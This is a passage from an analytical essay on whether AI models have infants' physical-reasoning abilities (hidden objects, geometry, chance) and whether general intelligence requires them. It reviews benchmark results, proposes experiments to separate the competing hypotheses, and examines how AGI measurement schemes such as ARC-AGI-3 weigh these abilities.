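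Two of their other findings are hard to reconcile. Models' scores on hidden objects, space and continuity were only weakly related to their scores on abilities that children acquire later, as we would expect if models can develop advanced abilities without the early ones. Yet most of the core abilities, including those three, predicted models' results on 26 public benchmarks. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that core knowledge is essential for higher reasoning. Better-trained models probably do better on nearly everything, though, so such correlations would appear even if no ability depended on another.

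We can learn little about current models from any of this. The newest models in the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Recent papers still cite the deficits. Zhang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, mention later studies that found multimodal models unreliable at reasoning about physical transformations and at recognising that things keep their properties when they look different. In November, Villar-Corrales and colleagues repeated that such models stay close to chance on surprise tests modelled on infant experiments, but that finding comes from Garrido and colleagues' 2025 paper. So the tests most like those given to infants were run on old models, while the one test with current models uses questions for adults.

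### Geometry

AI models can now contribute to research in geometry. In August 2026, Alpöge announced a proof, in a paper written with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. This roughly means that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on the sphere. Many mathematicians had tried and failed to settle the question, according to Quanta Magazine.

Models do much worse when they have to read a simple figure. *GeoPQA* (2025) asked which of two lines is longer, whether an angle is acute and whether two lines are parallel. People got more than 90% right, but even GPT-4o had significant difficulty. In *GeoThought* (2025), 87.5% of the best model's errors came from misjudging spatial relations in the diagram. The model defined "corresponding angles" correctly when asked, but still applied the term to the wrong pair.

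More recent papers report the same problem. *CVIF* (2026) describes perception errors as the main cause of failure on geometry problems with diagrams, and adds that models tend to infer what a diagram shows from the accompanying text. *Position* (2025) argues that such models turn an image into a fixed set of features before they start to reason, which loses details they later need, such as whether two line segments cross. On this account, more reasoning would not help, because it cannot recover those details.

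People can look back at a figure and check one part after another. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes the gap between people and models to the models' weakness at this skill. One of its tests was a version of the odd-one-out task that Dehaene and colleagues gave the Munduruku.

Two results complicate this account. *NoReGeo* (2026) tests models on geometry questions that do not require a chain of reasoning. On one set of questions about circles, Qwen2.5 scored 0% from a text description, while the version that accepts images scored 99% with the full picture, so pictures can greatly help some models. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) reports that networks trained on images respond to the kinds of concepts in Dehaene's figures much as people do. If so, machine vision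 may capture the relevant information, which may then be lost before the model produces an answer.

All these studies use drawn figures, and the evidence that infants understand those is weak. The geometric ability that toddlers most clearly have is using the shape of a room to get their bearings. Humanity's Sixth Sense has a few dozen questions about whether something in the surroundings is within reach, given the obstacles in the way. GPT-6 Astra scored 22% on these and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, although Astra did better on the test as a whole. There are too few of these questions to rank the two models with confidence, but the results suggest that a model's overall score is a poor guide to its spatial ability.

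### Chance

Most of the research on chance concerns whether models can produce random results, and they are bad at it. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions, then tested whether the numbers fit each distribution. When models produced many numbers at once, the median pass rate was 7%, or about one distribution in 15. When they produced each number in response to a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none of the distributions.

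The errors are often oddly specific. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that models choose the number 42 too often, probably because it is so common in their training data. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models produced nearly even coin tosses when the instructions were in one language but strongly favoured one side in another. The strongest models can avoid these errors by writing code or working through the steps of a random-number generator.

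These failures are not evidence that models lack the infant ability. Xu and Garcia's eight-month-olds judged whether a sample of balls matched the contents of a box, and did not have to produce a random sequence. Adults are also bad at producing one, and usually switch between heads and tails too often when they make up coin tosses.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity* and the other studies of sampling therefore provide little evidence about judgement. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) cites the most relevant result as background, which is that language models can estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses. This resembles how infants infer the contents of a box from a handful of balls. The paper concludes that models can describe a fair coin but struggle to simulate one.

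*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models infer relationships that the evidence does not support, though it leaves their judgements of random sequences for future work. People also see patterns that are not there, so this error is little evidence that a model lacks human intuition. Of the three infant abilities, current models are probably most likely to have a sense of chance, at least when the problem is given in words.

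### What the failures could mean

Luo, Li and Deng think that the models never acquired core knowledge. If they are right, and if we count these models as generally intelligent, then the infant abilities are not necessary for general intelligence. It would also be false that every learner must acquire those abilities before it can develop others.

The evidence does not show that the models lack these abilities entirely. Most models did better than chance on both versions of Li and colleagues' altered questions, and adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised average accuracy by more than six points. A model with no concept of hidden objects would be unlikely to benefit from such a reminder. Infants' knowledge is also patchy. A seven-month-old who is not surprised when a tall object vanishes into a short pot would lack object permanence by the standard that some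 people apply to machines.

It is also possible that the models have learned how objects behave but perceive scenes too poorly to use that knowledge. Guo and colleagues attributed just over half of the failures on their test to perception and only 5% to reasoning. The rest were bad inferences about what is not visible. These include the 21% of failures in which a model missed a decisive visual cue, which could just as well be counted as perception failures. Counting them that way raises perception's share to about three quarters. Mistakes about hidden quantities, the category closest to object permanence, make up only 7% of failures.

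Models did better when Guo and colleagues ran them inside software that let them inspect an image or video repeatedly. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7%, and the number of failures across four such set-ups fell from 944 to 759. But errors about depth hardly changed. Models mistook things that overlap in the picture for things that line up in space 102 times without the software and 101 times with it. Zooming in on a flat image does not restore the missing depth, but people routinely infer depth from flat photographs, so seeing more detail may not be enough.

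If poor vision explains most of the failures, current models do have the infant abilities, so their success in mathematics does not show whether general intelligence requires those abilities. It would be a mistake to conclude from someone's poor eyesight that they have no concept of a solid object, as the blind two-year-old who found her way around a room shows.

The scores are also rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30.0% on Humanity's Sixth Sense and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%, which narrowed the gap with people from 63 points to under 40. Anthropic's models went from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 44.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna did no better than its predecessor (21.0% against 21.6%). More reasoning does not reliably raise scores. GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about what happened before a picture was taken dropped by 14 points when Guo and colleagues raised its reasoning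 effort by one level.

If models catch up completely, they will have become expert mathematicians before they acquired ordinary visual judgement. This would not show that the infant abilities can come last, because a finished model's score does not show the order in which it learned things. During training, it may have picked up a crude understanding of objects from text and pictures long before it could prove a theorem, and built on that. To rule this out, researchers would have to test copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Tan and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, no developer has released these copies for any prominent family of such models.

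If the models caught up with infants, that would also not be evidence against the constitutive claim, because its supporters could say that the models became general only when they acquired the infant abilities.

Finally, one might deny that today's models are generally intelligent. If "general" means able to do almost any cognitive task that an ordinary adult can do, then a model that cannot tell whether two more books fit on a shelf is not generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics. By the looser standard that Chen and colleagues defended in *Nature*, the best models had already qualified by February 2026.

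One can defend the claim that general intelligence requires infant physical reasoning by denying that these models are generally intelligent, but only with a reason other than their failure on tests of physical intuition. Otherwise no model could be a counterexample, because any model that lacked the intuition would be disqualified for lacking it. The models' poor results on social questions could be another reason to deny that they are general. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to argue that the model is simply slow to learn anything new.

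## How a benchmark could tell the hypotheses apart

Each side in the dispute can explain why GPT-6 Astra is so much better at mathematics than at everyday visual judgement, so a useful benchmark would produce a result that at least one of the hypotheses rules out.

The table compares the predictions of four hypotheses: the constitutive claim, the causal claim, the claim that the infant abilities are not required, and a common-cause hypothesis. The common-cause hypothesis is a version of "not required" in which better data and more computing power improve both the infant abilities and everything else, although neither depends on the other. It also explains why the two usually improve together.

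| Hypothesis | System strong in other areas but without the infant abilities | Order during training | Removing physical experience | Training only the infant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive prerequisite | May exist, but does not count as general | Any | No prediction | No prediction |
| Causal prerequisite | Cannot develop | Infant abilities first | Weakens other abilities, if the infant abilities go too | Improves other abilities, if the gap was holding them back |
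| Not required | Can develop | Any | Need not affect other abilities | Need not affect other abilities |
| Common cause | Can develop, but is rare | Both rise together | Weakens physical skills only | Improves physical skills only |

Because the causal hypothesis covers every kind of learner, experiments on neural networks could refute it, but could support it only for networks like those tested.

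### Keeping physics out of the measure of generality

No experiment can test the constitutive hypothesis, because it is about what the term "general intelligence" should cover. A supporter can always say that a system without the infant abilities is not general, however well it performs on other tasks.

A test of the causal hypothesis can be circular in the same way. If the measure of general intelligence includes questions about stacking boxes, a system that knows nothing about objects will score lower for that reason alone. Generality would then appear to depend on physical knowledge only because the researchers had measured physical knowledge twice. The general score therefore has to come from tasks without physical content, such as proofs, programming, translation and contract law. Even ARC-AGI-3 would not qualify, because its puzzles assume that the solver has the idea of an object.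 To measure how fast a system learns, researchers could instead use an invented language or an unfamiliar formal logic.

The drawback of this restriction is that a system could do very well on the remaining tasks and still fall short of what many people mean by general intelligence. Researchers can still test, without circularity, whether abilities like language and mathematics depend on the infant ones. The claim that they do is weaker than "no general intelligence without physical intuition", but it is at least about how minds work.

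### Searching for a counterexample

The most direct test is to look for a system that is strong on the non-physical tasks but lacks the infant abilities. Researchers would decide what scores count as "strong" and "lacking" before testing, run both sets of tests on the same system, and find out why it failed any of them. One clear case would refute the causal hypothesis, unless the system had the abilities earlier and lost them. Networks can lose skills this way. For example, extra training on hands and coins pushed V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys well below chance.

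Finding out why a system failed is the hard part. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes two kinds of artificial agent that would mislead a test of object permanence. An "Achilles Heel" agent has object permanence but is weak at something else the task requires. A "Fraudster" agent lacks object permanence but behaves in a sophisticated way that makes it appear to have it. A multimodal model with poor vision might be an Achilles Heel agent, in which case its failures would not make it a counterexample.

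Failing to find a counterexample only weakly supports the causal hypothesis, because the common-cause hypothesis also implies that counterexamples are rare, and someone could still build one next year.

Correlating scores across many models cannot replace the search. Li and colleagues took this approach and found that most core abilities predicted results on public benchmarks. But if infant abilities are necessary for general intelligence, no model should have high general ability and low infant abilities. A single such model would refute the claim, even if a thousand others showed a strong correlation. If there is no such model, that may be because general progress has raised both kinds of ability in every model at once. A correlation can suggest where to look, but it cannot distinguish the causal hypothesis from the common-cause one.

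### Testing copies saved during training

To find out which abilities a model learns first, researchers would give the same tests to copies saved throughout its training.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, did this for several visual abilities. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. The network received one frame and a tenth of a slightly later frame, and had to fill in the rest of the later one. They then measured how much of the training each ability took to make 80% of its eventual gain. Judging which of two points is farther away took 4.6%, simple physics 8.7%, following motion 17.4%, and picking out whole objects 69.8%.

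The network did well on pushing and support long before it could tell where one object ended and the next began, probably because the physics test was easier. Its clips showed a hand moving one or two objects, the network received the hand's final position as a clue, and several models scored close to 100%. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects differences in difficulty, scoring and the highest score each test allows. They also left object permanence out of the physics test, because a network that sees only two frames has no memory of earlier ones.

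A better version would test each ability at several levels of difficulty, so that the order does not depend on one arbitrary threshold, and would repeat the whole training run a few times. It would also include tasks like proofs and translation, which Aw and colleagues had no reason to test.

Even this experiment could give strong evidence in only one direction. If a model became good at proofs while it was still guessing about hidden objects, the causal hypothesis would be false. If the infant abilities came first, the result would fit every hypothesis, because learners usually master easy things before hard ones. For example, children learn to use a spoon before they learn to multiply, even though multiplication doesn't depend on using a spoon.

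### Training with and without physical experience

Researchers can get better evidence of causation by training two models that differ only in their physical experience. The closest experiment so far is in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). All the models received the same 250 billion tokens of text, but the amount of image data varied. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same with or without images, but the models trained with images did better on spatial problems posed entirely in words.

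The image data in that comparison included captions and other text, so models that received it had more language to learn from and more training overall. The pictures may not have made the difference. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training two versions of a model at each of six sizes on the same words in the same order, including the captions. One version also received the pictures, while the other got blank filler in their place.

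The two versions' prediction errors on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13%. On text that came with pictures, the version without pictures did worse, and the gap grew from under 4% to about 8% as training increased. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and programming, were nearly the same. But pictures helped the largest model with some spatial problems posed in words. The gains persisted most in locating things, navigation and planning, and were less consistent in geometry and physical common sense.

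This is the best evidence so far against the causal hypothesis, which implies that a system without physical knowledge should do worse at other things too. However, the experiment removed one source of physical knowledge, as blindness does, but may not have removed the knowledge itself. The version without pictures was still trained on 250 billion tokens about a world full of solid objects, and it was not consistently worse at physical common sense. The pictures were also mostly isolated stills, which can't show a ball rolling behind a screen and coming out again. The largest model used only 3 billion parameters at a time, so it may have been too weak at reasoning for a lack of physical knowledge to matter.

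A stricter experiment would train both models on video but change the physics for one of them. The first model would train on ordinary videos, and the second on an equal number of videos in which objects vanish behind screens and pass through one another at random. Both would train only on text such as proofs and computer code, to keep them from learning about objects through language. The researchers would first have to check that the two models made different predictions about objects. If they did, and the second model still learned to prove theorems as well as the first, the causal hypothesis would be false for mathematics.

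There is also some evidence of influence in the opposite direction, from language to vision. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were all trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, plus up to 200 billion tokens of language. Every increase in language improved their understanding of images, though it also increased the total amount of training. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that language helps vision, while vision hardly affects language. Children see for a year before they talk, but in these networks language seems to help vision more than the reverse.

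Comparing existing models is much less informative. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste and smell like. Models trained on images did no better than text-only ones. That is surprising, but the models also differed in size, training text and much else, and any of these differences could have hidden a benefit of training on images.

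### Training the infant abilities alone

Researchers could also add the infant abilities to a model that seems to lack them, instead of taking physical experience away, and see what else improves. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reports a small experiment of this kind. It was about the difference between living and non-living things, which infants also learn early but is not one of the three abilities at issue here.

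The researchers showed their networks a figure approaching one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the network had to predict where the figure would go next. A person or animal would follow the object, while a suitcase would return to the same place. One network received a label that marked the figure as animate or inanimate. After training on 320 examples, it made no mistakes on new objects, while an otherwise identical network without the label got about 80% right. When the figures were also new, the scores were 100% and 65%.

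The label made a large difference, but Treger and Ullman had designed the task so that the right answer depended on that distinction. Their result shows that a concept helps a network learn things that build directly on it. The causal hypothesis requires gains in more distant skills, such as arithmetic, which the result doesn't show.

Other researchers have found that training one skill can improve a fairly distant one, but the gains don't favour physical skills. *TRON* (2026) describes models that each trained on a single visual ability. Spatial training raised scores on problems about angles and lengths by 12.6 points, which fits the causal hypothesis, but training on mathematics raised scores on a maze test by 20 points. In *MARO* (2026), models that practised social interaction with other agents typically gained 2.5 to 3.3 points in mathematics and in following instructions. A similar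 gain after training on hidden balls would therefore be weak evidence that physical reasoning has a special role.

Superficial features of the training examples matter too. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), models trained on grid and board puzzles seemed to get worse at predicting ordinary web text. The length of the puzzles' questions and answers explained most of the effect, so the result doesn't show that spatial practice damages language. Puzzles that a model mastered completely also didn't bring larger gains elsewhere than those it had half learned.

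A convincing experiment would therefore need these steps.

1. Make several copies of one model.
2. Train one copy on events that involve hidden, solid or falling objects. Train another on social or word games of the same length and difficulty, and a third on videos in which objects jump about at random.
3. Check that the first copy has learned the infant abilities, using kinds of event that it has never seen.
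4. Compare all the copies on tasks without physical content.

If only the copy with the infant abilities improved, that would be evidence against the common-cause hypothesis, which implies that the benefits stay within physical tasks. But even a large gain would show only that the abilities help, not that they are prerequisites. The lack of a gain would also be ambiguous, because the model might already have had as much of the infant abilities as it needed.

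### How much one result should change our minds

The value of a counterexample depends on the quality of the test, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose we start with even odds that the infant abilities are required for general intelligence, and then test one system that everyone accepts as general. Let *e* be the probability that a system with these abilities fails the test, perhaps because it misreads the picture. Assume for now that a system without them always fails.

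If the abilities are required, the system must have them, so it fails only by mistake, with probability *e*. If they are not required, assume that half of general systems have them anyway. The probability of failure is then 0.5 + 0.5*e*, because the half without the abilities fail and a share *e* of the other half fail by mistake.

With *e* = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.55. A failure favours "not required" by 5.5 to 1 and raises our confidence in it from 50% to 85%. With *e* = 0.4, they are 0.40 and 0.70, so a failure favours "not required" by only 1.75 to 1 and raises our confidence to 64%.

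A pass has probability 1 − *e* if the abilities are required and half that if they are not. The error *e* cancels out of the ratio, so a pass always favours "required" by 2 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 67%.

A better test therefore makes failures far more informative but does not make passes any more informative. On a test like Humanity's Sixth Sense, where misreading the picture accounts for about half or more of the failures, *e* is probably high, so a wrong answer should not change our beliefs much.

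The other assumptions also matter. If general progress nearly always produces the infant abilities, as the common-cause hypothesis implies, perhaps 90% of general systems have them without needing them. A pass then favours "required" by only 1.1 to 1, and with *e* = 0.1, a failure favours "not required" by 1.9 to 1. If only half of systems have the abilities, but those without them can pass half the time by using a shortcut, a failure favours "not required" by 3 to 1 instead of 5.5 to 1. A pass favours "required" by 1.3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

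Several failures are stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. Three independent failures with *e* = 0.1 would favour "not required" by 5.5 × 5.5 × 5.5, or about 166 to 1. But if the three models share an image encoder that blurs fine detail, they will all fail for the same reason, and together they may be little stronger evidence than one failure. The 230 models that Li and colleagues tested were not all independent. For example, the sample included both Qwen2-VL and versions of it with extra training in reasoning. Even models from different companies may share training data and methods.

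### Designing the test of infant abilities

Researchers on two projects have thought a lot about how to make such tests valid. One project is Machine Common Sense, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Moore, a psychologist on its evaluation team, says in the talk *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* that the programme aims to improve AI's common sense as a step towards AGI. The other is the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which tests expectations about the goals and actions of others. It doesn't measure any of the three infant abilities, but researchers have given it to both babies and machines.

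*Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, describes the Machine Common Sense tests. In one test, an object crosses a room without interruption in the possible version, but briefly vanishes in the impossible version and reappears where it would have been had it kept moving. The two scenes are otherwise identical, which makes them a minimal pair. Some rooms contain two screens, and in the impossible version the object never appears in the gap between them, as in Spelke and colleagues' experiment with four-month-olds.

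The test also varies whether there are screens, whether the system has seen the object in training, and whether the object moves straight across, moves in depth or flies in an arc. That gives 24 combinations. If a system does well only when there are no screens, it probably has trouble with hidden objects. If it fails whenever the object moves in an arc, with or without screens, the cause is something other than hidden objects. A single overall score would not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

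On average, the systems judged the possible scenes better when there were no screens and when paths were straight rather than arced. Every system was also more likely to call a possible scene impossible than to call an impossible scene possible. A test that used only impossible scenes would have overrated all of them, since a program that calls everything impossible would get a perfect score on it. To measure this bias, Moore and colleagues also included scenes in which very little happens.

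*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, shows how a well-chosen pair of outcomes can expose a shortcut. In one task, a simple shape on a grid goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects trade places. If the shape's goal is that object, it should now go to the object's new location. An observer who has noticed only the location will expect the shape to return to the old one.

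Three neural networks trained on thousands of simpler scenes and learned them well. On this task, two scored 48%, about the same as guessing, and tended to predict that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The third scored 26%, far enough below chance to show that it had learned which place the shape went to instead of which object. All three scored above 90% at predicting that a shape would take an efficient path, which a network can do if it has learned only to find the shortest route.

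Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then gave the six kinds of task to 11-month-olds over Zoom (*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, 2023). The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two tasks, when the shape went to the other object (barely significant, at p = 0.049) and when an efficient shape took a needless detour. Their looking times showed no clear difference in the other four.

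The benchmark's designers had based all the tasks on earlier infant studies. In one task, a model was supposed to expect efficient movement only from shapes that had moved efficiently before. Stojnić and colleagues found no evidence that infants make this distinction, so a machine could have lost marks for responding as infants do. The animations may have been too sparse for the infants, in which case they may have been too sparse for the machines too. Without infant results, nobody can tell whether a low-scoring machine falls short of infants or the test misrepresents what infants do.

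The networks still did not resemble the infants. Across the six tasks, their patterns of surprise were farther from the infants' pattern than that of a dummy model that always assigned both outcomes equal surprise.

A high score on the benchmark doesn't require a general system either. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program that scored almost perfectly on most of the tasks. Its designers built in the assumption that agents have preferences and pursue them more or less efficiently. So passing an infant test is interesting mainly when the system wasn't built for it.

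Testing an ability in several formats helps to show whether a model lacks the ability or struggles with the format. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns experiments with infants and children into written questions, but says that images might suit some of the experiments better. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues use a program to generate new short stories about physical and social situations, so that models can't have seen them before. The 147 people in their study generally did better than GPT-4o and three other models. Machine Common Sense planned a more active format, in which a system watches a reward disappear behind one of two screens and then has to go to the correct side of the room. This is closer to what Hood's two-year-olds had to do when they searched for the ball.

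Testing in several formats can give stronger evidence than testing in one. Suppose a system with the infant abilities has a 40% chance of failing in any one format. If its errors in video, text and action were independent, it would fail in all three only 6.4% of the time. By the same calculation as before, failing in all three would favour "not required" by about 8 to 1, while failing in one would favour it by less than 2 to 1. In practice, the errors would overlap somewhat, so the combined evidence would be weaker than this.

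### When developers train on the test

Once a benchmark becomes a target, developers start to train on it or on similar material. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) covers PHYRE, a game in which the player places a ball so that two other objects end up touching once everything starts to move. The game has 25 types of puzzle, with 100 variants each, and programs scored much higher on types they had trained on. On a measure that rewards solving puzzles in few attempts, the standard learning program scored 77% on new variants of those types, but only 37% on new types. The best programs in the survey scored 86% and 56%.

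The lower numbers are better estimates of how these programs would handle an unfamiliar problem. Someone who saw only the higher numbers would think that the programs had nearly mastered the physics of the game. A test of infant abilities should therefore hold back whole kinds of event from training, not just particular colours and camera angles.

Keeping the answers secret provides some protection. Facebook's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning from video does this for the held-out part of IntPhys 2, so developers have to submit their models' answers to get a score. But a developer who knows what the questions look like can still produce thousands of similar videos and train on those.

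Such training damages the search for counterexamples in two ways. If models learn the test without learning the ability, a pass is no longer evidence that they have it, as the calculation with shortcuts showed. A failure is still evidence that a model lacks the ability, perhaps stronger evidence than before, because the model failed despite the practice. If the models do learn the ability, they can no longer serve as counterexamples, so researchers should keep copies of today's models.

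### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test whether the system can invent a new physical theory, not whether it has infant abilities, so it is relevant to Zahavy's argument that such inventions require simulated physical experience.

To find out whether physical experience mattered, researchers would have to combine the proposal with matched training instead of testing a single system. Two systems would read the same old books and journals, and one could also experiment in a simulated world with falling boxes and accelerating elevators. If the system without the simulator found the theory, Zahavy would be wrong. If only the system with the simulator found it, especially repeatedly, that would support Zahavy. If neither found it, we would learn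 very little, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it.

A 1911 cutoff is too late for this purpose. The system's knowledge would have to stop at the end of 1906, because Einstein had the idea of the falling observer in 1907 and published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration that same year. A system that knew everything in print by 1911 would start with the insight that Zahavy attributes to physical imagination, and Zahavy already grants that a model could plausibly derive the rest from Einstein's assumptions. Success from that starting point would be a remarkable feat of reasoning, but it would not refute the argument.

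Other hints would be easy to let in by accident. A later edition of an old textbook might have a footnote about curved space, and a video of astronauts floating in orbit would reveal what free fall feels like. The experimenters, who know the answer, could also steer the system through their choice of questions. Text from before 1907 is scarce, so if the system failed, the cause might be too little text rather than a lack of physical experience.

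## How the answer changes the measurement and forecasting of AGI

Suppose researchers build a good test of infants' physical-reasoning abilities, and the best available model scores 60 out of 100. How much this should change anyone's estimate of the distance to AGI depends on how they think those abilities relate to general intelligence.

If infant physical-reasoning abilities are part of general intelligence, as the constitutive hypothesis holds, then a system must pass a test of them to count as AGI, however good it is at mathematics. The case for requiring a pass is weaker under the causal hypothesis, which holds that the abilities are needed to develop general intelligence, because a finished system could have lost them.

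If general intelligence does not require infant physical-reasoning abilities, a measure of AGI can still include them as one component among several. A system that knows how objects behave can solve more problems than an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so it is more general. But a high score on another component can offset a low score on the infant test.

The third use of infant physical-reasoning scores is as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the thing it predicts, as the number of building permits changes before the number of houses built. The causal hypothesis justifies this use. If it is true, low scores mean AGI is some way off, and rising scores are an early sign of it. If the common-cause hypothesis is true, the scores rise along with other capabilities and give no advance warning.

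Tests of everyday physical judgement would have been a poor leading indicator of mathematical ability, because models' mathematical ability rose far ahead of their scores on these tests. The tests might be better at predicting when robots will do housework. To check whether they help predict general ability, researchers could collect dated scores for many models and forecast next year's general score from this year's, then see whether adding the score for infant physical reasoning improves the forecast.

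### Where existing schemes put these abilities

*A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten components worth 10 points each, and counts a system as AGI if it gets all 100. The abilities closest to infant physical reasoning are spread over several components rather than forming one of their own.

| Part of the scheme | Points | Example of what a system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | Say in writing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
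| Visual perception | 4 | Recognise images, and tell whether an animated scene is physically plausible |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Rotate and fold shapes mentally |
| Geometry | 2 | Solve a school problem about a rectangle inside a quarter-circle |
| Probability | 2 | Work out the chance that one of several dice shows a six |

GPT-5 scored 57 overall. It got full marks for common sense, geometry and probability, half marks for perception and no marks for visual reasoning. The dice problem is very different from judging whether a handful of balls is a likely sample from a box, so full marks for probability are little evidence of whether GPT-5 has the infant version of the ability.

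A model that failed only the video test would score 98, and one that also failed the common-sense questions and visual reasoning would score 94. Neither would count as AGI, which requires 100. The infant abilities therefore make little difference to the score until a system gets close to 100, when they can determine whether it qualifies. To pass the video test, a system has to score above 85% on IntPhys 2, far above the score of any network that Bordes and colleagues tested.

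The paper compares the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. That comparison fits a minimum score for each ability better than a sum of scores. The paper warns that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia, and it recommends publishing the separate scores as well as the total. Even the ten separate scores are too coarse to show a gap in the infant abilities. A system that fails only at telling possible videos from impossible ones would get 8 out of 10 for visual processing, as would one that fails only at reading clocks.

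Google DeepMind's scheme could hide the same gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception and memory, and two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. Intuitive physics, including object permanence and gravity, is one of four kinds of commonsense problem solving, which is one of five kinds of problem solving. It also appears under memory, as something a system should know. The paper doesn't set weights, but if every item counted equally with the others in its group, intuitive physics would make up a twentieth of the problem-solving score. A model that was excellent at mathematics and programming could then outscore most people on problem solving while failing tests of object permanence.

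Under their protocol, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks, ideally ones that its developers have never seen and that an independent party has audited. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

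When a system's score is the percentage of people it outperforms, being slightly worse than people at something nearly everyone can do gives it a very low score. People get nearly everything right on IntPhys 2, so a system that answered 86% correctly, enough to meet the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, might still do worse than almost everyone in the sample. Adults differ much more in mathematics, so a mediocre system can beat half of them. Reporting intuitive physics separately could therefore make a modest shortfall look severe, while averaging it into problem solving could hide a severe one.

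Burnell and colleagues hold that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This threshold applies to whole faculties, so infant physical-reasoning abilities might not affect whether a system meets it. They also think some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. Their threshold is therefore for matching people, and they do not claim that every possible general intelligence would have to meet it.

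DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) asked for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Leaving out perception and problem solving makes sense if intuitive physics is one small component, but much less sense if it is a prerequisite for everything else.

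Infant development has a larger role in the Tong test. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing an AI agent in a simulated world of objects and people. Testers would rate the agent's vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning on five levels each, based partly on infant milestones. They would also rate its values. For example, an agent that moves a cup away from the edge of a table without being asked would have to foresee that the cup could fall and want to prevent it.

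An agent's level on each scale is the highest at which it can complete tasks. This is reasonable for children, who usually reach the milestones in a similar order. But a system that proves theorems and loses track of hidden balls could miss the infant levels and still get the top rating for reasoning, unless testers also required it to pass every lower level. The platform can also use a library of other models to supply abilities that a model lacks. A language model could then take the test without any motor skills of its own, but the result would describe the combined system.

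Peng and colleagues want AGI to have a real or virtual body, largely because they think its purpose is to serve people, including by dealing with crying babies and spilled coffee. This is a good reason to test a household assistant on physical tasks, but a weak reason to say that a system without physical skills lacks general intelligence.

### What ARC assumes

François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knows and how much practice it has had. To compare learners fairly, Chollet wanted the puzzles to rely only on knowledge everyone has from early childhood. He drew on Spelke's work to list this core knowledge, which includes objects, number and simple geometry. ARC therefore presupposes core knowledge and is meant to measure what a system can do with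 it.

This makes a low score hard to interpret. The system may lack the concept of an object, or it may have it but be slow to work out the rules of a new game. A high score is more informative, because a system that solves nearly all the games must have in some form whatever core knowledge they require.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, rose from under 10% to nearly 100% in eight weeks. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. But Grok 4.7 scored only 10% in September.

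The results also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but that it reached 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. At low reasoning effort the difference was even larger, 17.5% against 98.0%. The games were the same, so the difference probably reflects how well the model could keep track of its own work rather than what it knew about objects.

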